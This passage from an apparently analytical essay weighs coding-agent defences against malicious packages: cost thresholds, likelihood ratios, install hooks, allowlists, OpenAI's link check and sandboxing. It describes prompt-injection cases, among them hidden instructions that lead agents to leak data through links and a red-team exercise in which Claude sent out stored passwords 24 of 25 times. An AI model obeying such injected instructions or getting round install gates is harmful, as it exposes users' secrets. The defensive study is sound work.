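Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (L + C) > C, so the threshold is:

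p > C / (L + C)

In an invented example, malware on a work computer costs $10,000 to clean up, and a short delay costs $20. Delaying a file is then worthwhile if the probability that it is malware is above a threshold of 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. Blocking every program file found on only one machine had a precision of 1/81, or about 1.2%, so delaying such files would be worthwhile even though 80 of every 81 would be harmless. If stopping a file cost $500, the threshold would be 4.8%, and it would be better to let the file run. The break-even cost is $125.

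The delay is worthwhile in this example because malware was fairly common among those files, not because being on one machine was suspicious. About 1.6% of the files found on more machines were also malicious, so the same calculation would justify delaying them. Looking up a signal is useful only if the answer could move the probability across the threshold.

The rule is easier to combine with Bayes' rule if it uses odds. Dividing both sides of the first inequality by (1 − p) × L gives:

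prior odds × likelihood ratio > C / L

If one in 10,000 of the items an agent encounters is harmful, a $20 delay is justified only by a likelihood ratio above 20, and a $500 refusal only by one above 500. A domain age under 30 days has a ratio of about 16, and PREDATOR, a system that scores domains at registration, achieved 200. When harm is this uncommon, newness alone rarely justifies an expensive response.

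### The three-day-old package with forty downloads

In the invented registry, 100 of 100,000 packages are harmful, and a rule flags any package that is both less than a week old and downloaded fewer than a hundred times. The following figures for each signal by itself are also invented.

| Signal | Harmful packages | Harmless packages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a week old | 84% | 6% | 14 |
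| Fewer than a hundred downloads | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Both | 80% | 5% | 16 |

Multiplying the separate ratios gives 14 × 4.5 = 63. The posterior odds would be 63:999, or a 5.9% probability of harm. But the true ratio for the combination is 16, so the true probability is 1.6%.

Multiplying the two signals' ratios is correct only if the signals are independent among harmful packages and also among harmless ones. They are not independent here, because five-sixths of the harmless new packages have few downloads. Once the agent knows that a package is new, a low download count has a ratio of only (80/84) / (5/6), or 1.14. Multiplying the ratio for newness, 14, by 1.14 gives the correct combined ratio of 16.

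This mistake can change the agent's decision. If refusing a safe package costs $500 and installing malware costs $10,000, refusing is worthwhile only when the probability of malware is above 4.8%. An agent that believed the 5.9% figure would therefore refuse a package that it would have accepted using the correct figure.

A scan of the package's code is closer to being independent of its age. Suppose a scanner catches half of all malware and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless packages, which was MalGuard's false-positive rate. If it flagged the three-day-old package, the probability of harm would rise from 1.6% to 94%, so an agent should nearly always stop after a warning from such a scanner. If it found nothing, the probability would fall only by half, to 0.8%.

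### The same package under two sets of stakes

Suppose the agent can install the package now, wait three days, or refuse it and write the code itself. Waiting costs $20 and gives others time to expose half of this kind of malware. Writing the code costs $500. The table shows the expected cost of each choice at a 1.6% probability of harm, again with invented figures.

| Response | Empty container (malware costs $50) | Laptop with company passwords (malware costs $10,000) |
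|---|---|---|
| Install now | $0.80 | $158 |
| Wait three days | $20 | $99 |
| Refuse and write the code | $492 | $492 |

The agent should install the package immediately in the container but wait before installing it on the laptop. Refusing is cheapest only if malware would cost more than about $60,000, which is quite possible if the passwords give access to a company's servers.

The figure for waiting depends heavily on how quickly other people find the malware. Hijacked releases of popular packages usually disappear within hours, but the malicious packages in Ohm and colleagues' collection had been available for a median of 67 days. If other people would find less than about an eighth of the malware within three days, waiting would be worse than installing the package immediately.

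Vishal Agarwal, the executive whom ReversingLabs interviewed, says that whether to update quickly, keep an old version or wait depends on what a dependency can reach and how much harm a compromise would do. An agent can often find out what a dependency can reach, for example by checking whether its environment contains passwords, but someone usually has to tell it how much harm a compromise would do.

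### Install gates

An install gate is a program that checks a package before the installer runs. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, wrote one for Claude Code after testing how coding agents handle setup instructions that contain traps, such as misspelled package names and untrusted sources. Their gate is a hook, which the harness runs before it carries out a command. When the agent tries to install a Python package, the hook makes seven checks, including whether the package exists on PyPI, whether its first release is less than 30 days old and whether it comes from a trusted source. If any check fails, the hook blocks the command and gives the agent the reason.

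The hook caught 10 of the 11 attacks that the researchers designed it for. The checks on names, sources, settings and known vulnerabilities caught all ten, and the researchers don't credit the age check with any of them.

The only measurement of false alarms also leaves out the age check. The name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, including tomli, which is one letter away from toml. Testing the age check on the same packages would have revealed little about its false alarms, because hardly any package becomes that popular within a month of its release.

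By the earlier estimates, PyPI gains roughly 440 new names a day, so a 30-day age check would block about 13,000 packages at any time, of which perhaps 0.6% are malicious. If installing a malicious package costs $10,000, the check would save money only if blocking a harmless one costs less than about $60. The malicious share could be very different among the new packages that agents try to install.

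Safe Chain, a free tool from the security company Aikido, checks the age of the package version rather than the age of the package name. In *Safe Chain now enforces a minimum package age before install*, Sharma explains that it holds back versions less than 24 hours old and installs the last clean one instead. This would have blocked the malicious axios release, which a check on the name's age would have let through. However, Safe Chain would allow the three-day-old package, which is too new for Bagmar and Saraf's hook. Sharma reports that Safe Chain blocked infected packages that were still on npm, but gives no rate of misses or false alarms.

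A gate also has to cover every way of installing something. The hook reads only the install command, so it misses packages that other commands install from a project's files. Bagmar and Saraf suggest checking the final list of packages the installer has selected, which would also cover indirect dependencies, such as the helper package in the axios attack.

### Network allowlists

Coding agents' network controls mostly rely on allowlists, which are lists of permitted addresses. GitHub limits its Copilot cloud agent to such a list by default. The recommended list includes the package registries for popular programming languages, so that the agent can download dependencies. An agent with an allowlist still needs an install gate, because it can download a ten-minute-old package from npm even though it can't open an unlisted website of any age.

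GitHub's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts from its command line, not MCP servers or the steps that prepare its environment. When it blocks a request, it adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change, showing the blocked address and the command that made the request. A company could use these warnings to count false alarms.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar control for the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can turn internet access off or limit it to certain domains and kinds of request. OpenAI says that Codex has no network access by default when it runs on a user's own computer. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

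Claude Code has an optional sandbox, which limits the files and domains its commands can reach. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, it asks the user about each domain that isn't on the approved list, unless an administrator has set it to block such domains automatically. "New" here means new to the list, so a ten-year-old domain produces the same question as one registered an hour ago. Including the domain's age in the question would help the user answer it, but none of these controls appears to do so.

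Allowlists can also stop legitimate work. In the forum discussion *Codex internet access not working*, one user's tests couldn't reach an outside service. Another user's requests kept failing even though the settings allowed common package sources and OpenAI's own API. One reply suggested sending the requests through a proxy, so the allowlist may not have caused the failures. None of these companies seems to have published how many harmless requests its allowlist blocks.

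### OpenAI's check for known addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a check that treats rarity as a warning for a different reason, which is that opening a link can itself leak data. If an attacker uses hidden instructions to get an agent to open a link containing the user's email address, the attacker can read the address in the site's logs. This can happen even if the page contains nothing harmful, and the user may not notice.

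The check works as follows:

1. A crawler records addresses that it finds on public web pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
4. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site or asks the user to approve the address.

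An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain secrets from it. One made from a user's private data will probably be unique, so the check should detect nearly every attempt to put a secret into a single new address. Its false-positive rate depends on how often agents need pages that the crawler hasn't recorded. OpenAI gives no figure, though it elsewhere calls the cases in which it detects a possible leak "rare".

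This check tests whether a crawler has already recorded the address, regardless of the site's age or popularity. An unrecorded address on a famous website would fail, while a day-old phishing page would pass if the crawler had already found it. OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites as insufficient, partly because many trusted sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. It also warns that the check doesn't show whether a page's content is safe. To avoid phishing, an agent therefore still needs information about the domain's age or reputation.

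This protection also affects some legitimate sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* says that if a site has opted out of being catalogued by OpenAI, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to it. ChatGPT therefore treats these sites like unknown ones. The security blog Embrace The Red, in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, calls the check a significant improvement but says small leaks remain possible.

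### A rule outside the model, or an instruction to it?

A developer could tell an agent to check the age and downloads of every package. Such instructions change what agents do, but mostly for the danger they mention. Bagmar and Saraf gave three versions of Codex increasingly specific warnings and tested them on a hidden link to an untrusted package source and on a package version with a known vulnerability. The table shows how often the agents avoided or reported each problem before installing anything.

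| Instruction | Untrusted source | Vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Check names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Specific rules about untrusted sources | 93% | 0% |

Each figure for the untrusted source comes from only 15 runs, so 87% and 93% differ by a single run. The zeros are more informative, because even a detailed warning about sources didn't help the models detect vulnerable versions. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an instruction to check versions for known vulnerabilities raised detection from 2 runs in 10 to all 10. The models could evidently recognize the vulnerabilities but didn't look for them unless asked. None of the instructions mentioned age or downloads, so it is unknown how reliably an agent would check those.

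The same model can also behave differently in another harness. Bagmar and Saraf gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same project in Claude Code and in GitHub's Copilot CLI. It avoided an untrusted source in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. The result was reversed when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a different source, which it avoided in 10 runs with Copilot CLI and in none with Claude Code. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that works in one product will work in another.

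Agents also notice some problems too late. In tests with misspelled or altered package names, agents tried to install the wrong package in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they pointed out the problem afterwards. If an attacker had owned the name, malware could have run before the agent pointed out the problem.

A rule outside the model still applies when the model follows an instruction to ignore the danger. Sharma and colleagues asked Claude Code to add a package that didn't exist and told it not to check the registry. It complied, but their tool YUL, which checks dependencies from inside the harness, blocked the change. This was a single demonstration, but ordinary code will give the same result each time.

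The timing of a check also matters. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a rule that blocks an agent from publishing code until a security scan has covered every recent edit. Each edit must be followed by a scan, so the agent can't publish changes it made after the last one. An age check needs a similar safeguard, because an agent could otherwise look up the age of one version and install another.

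Fixed rules miss things that a model can work out from context. The attack that got past Bagmar and Saraf's hook was an error message telling the agent to install a real but unrelated package. The package passed every check, but all the agents they tested refused to install it, often because nothing else in the project mentioned it. It makes sense to have code look up package ages and enforce limits, while the model judges whether the user's task needs the package. The model should be able to add a reason for caution but not override those limits.

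### Limiting what the agent can reach

Age and popularity help estimate p, the probability of harm. Isolation reduces L, the loss, so it also helps against old, widely downloaded malware that no age or popularity check would catch. In the invented example, moving the three-day-old package from the laptop to the empty container cuts the expected loss from $158 to less than $1, so isolation is worthwhile if it costs less than about $157 for that install.

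Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company moved towards this approach. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. A sandbox that let the agent work freely within set limits reduced the number of requests by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send out stored passwords. When the company repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the passwords 24 times. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little to mark it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only isolation, in the form of limits on file and network access, would reliably have stopped the leak.

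Those limits have to be narrow. In another case, a malicious file caused Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The network allowlist permitted the upload because Claude can't work without that service. The domain was old, popular and trusted, so checking its age or popularity would not have helped. Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account each request used as well as where it was going.

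Isolation can also prevent a company's security software from seeing what the agent does, as some of Anthropic's customers found. Anthropic warns that an isolated agent can still leak any data it can read if it has network access, and can still alter a project it is allowed to edit. Malware in a container could therefore add code to the project that later runs on the user's laptop.

A package also has to leave the container eventually if the finished program depends on it. Until then, isolation can let the agent keep working while the package ages. If an agent spends two weeks building a program in a container, the three-day-old package will be 17 days old by the end. The agent should then check the package again before the program runs anywhere with real passwords.

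### What would a trial need to record?

No published trial seems to have tested whether age and popularity checks make agents safer in ordinary use. Singla and colleagues have proposed a benchmark that would partly address this by giving agents the same programming tasks with and without a stated policy on packages. The comparison would help separate agents' ability to follow rules from their ability to make good decisions unprompted. The benchmark would judge each package version by the vulnerabilities known on a fixed date. The proposed measurements don't include a package's age or downloads, but researchers could add them.

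A trial of an install gate would need to record the following for every install, including those the gate allowed:

- the name age, version age and download count at that moment, since all three change later
- where the agent got the name, such as the user's request, a web page or its own memory
- the gate's decision and what the agent did next, including any attempt to get round a block
- what the package could have reached, which helps to estimate L
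- the time lost and whether the agent finished the task, which help to estimate C
- whether anyone found the package to be harmful over the following months

At first, the gate should only record what it would have blocked. If it blocked packages from the start, the researchers couldn't observe how the work would have gone without it. They should also have someone inspect a random sample of the packages it allowed. Otherwise, they would count undiscovered malware as harmless.

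False alarms would be fairly easy to measure. If a gate flagged 1% of 5,000 harmless installs, the true rate would probably be between 0.7% and 1.3%. Recall would be much harder to measure. If one install in 10,000 is malicious, researchers would need about 500,000 installs to observe 50 malicious ones. They could get an answer sooner by replaying known attacks against a copy of the registry as it was on the day of each attack, though this would leave out undiscovered attacks.
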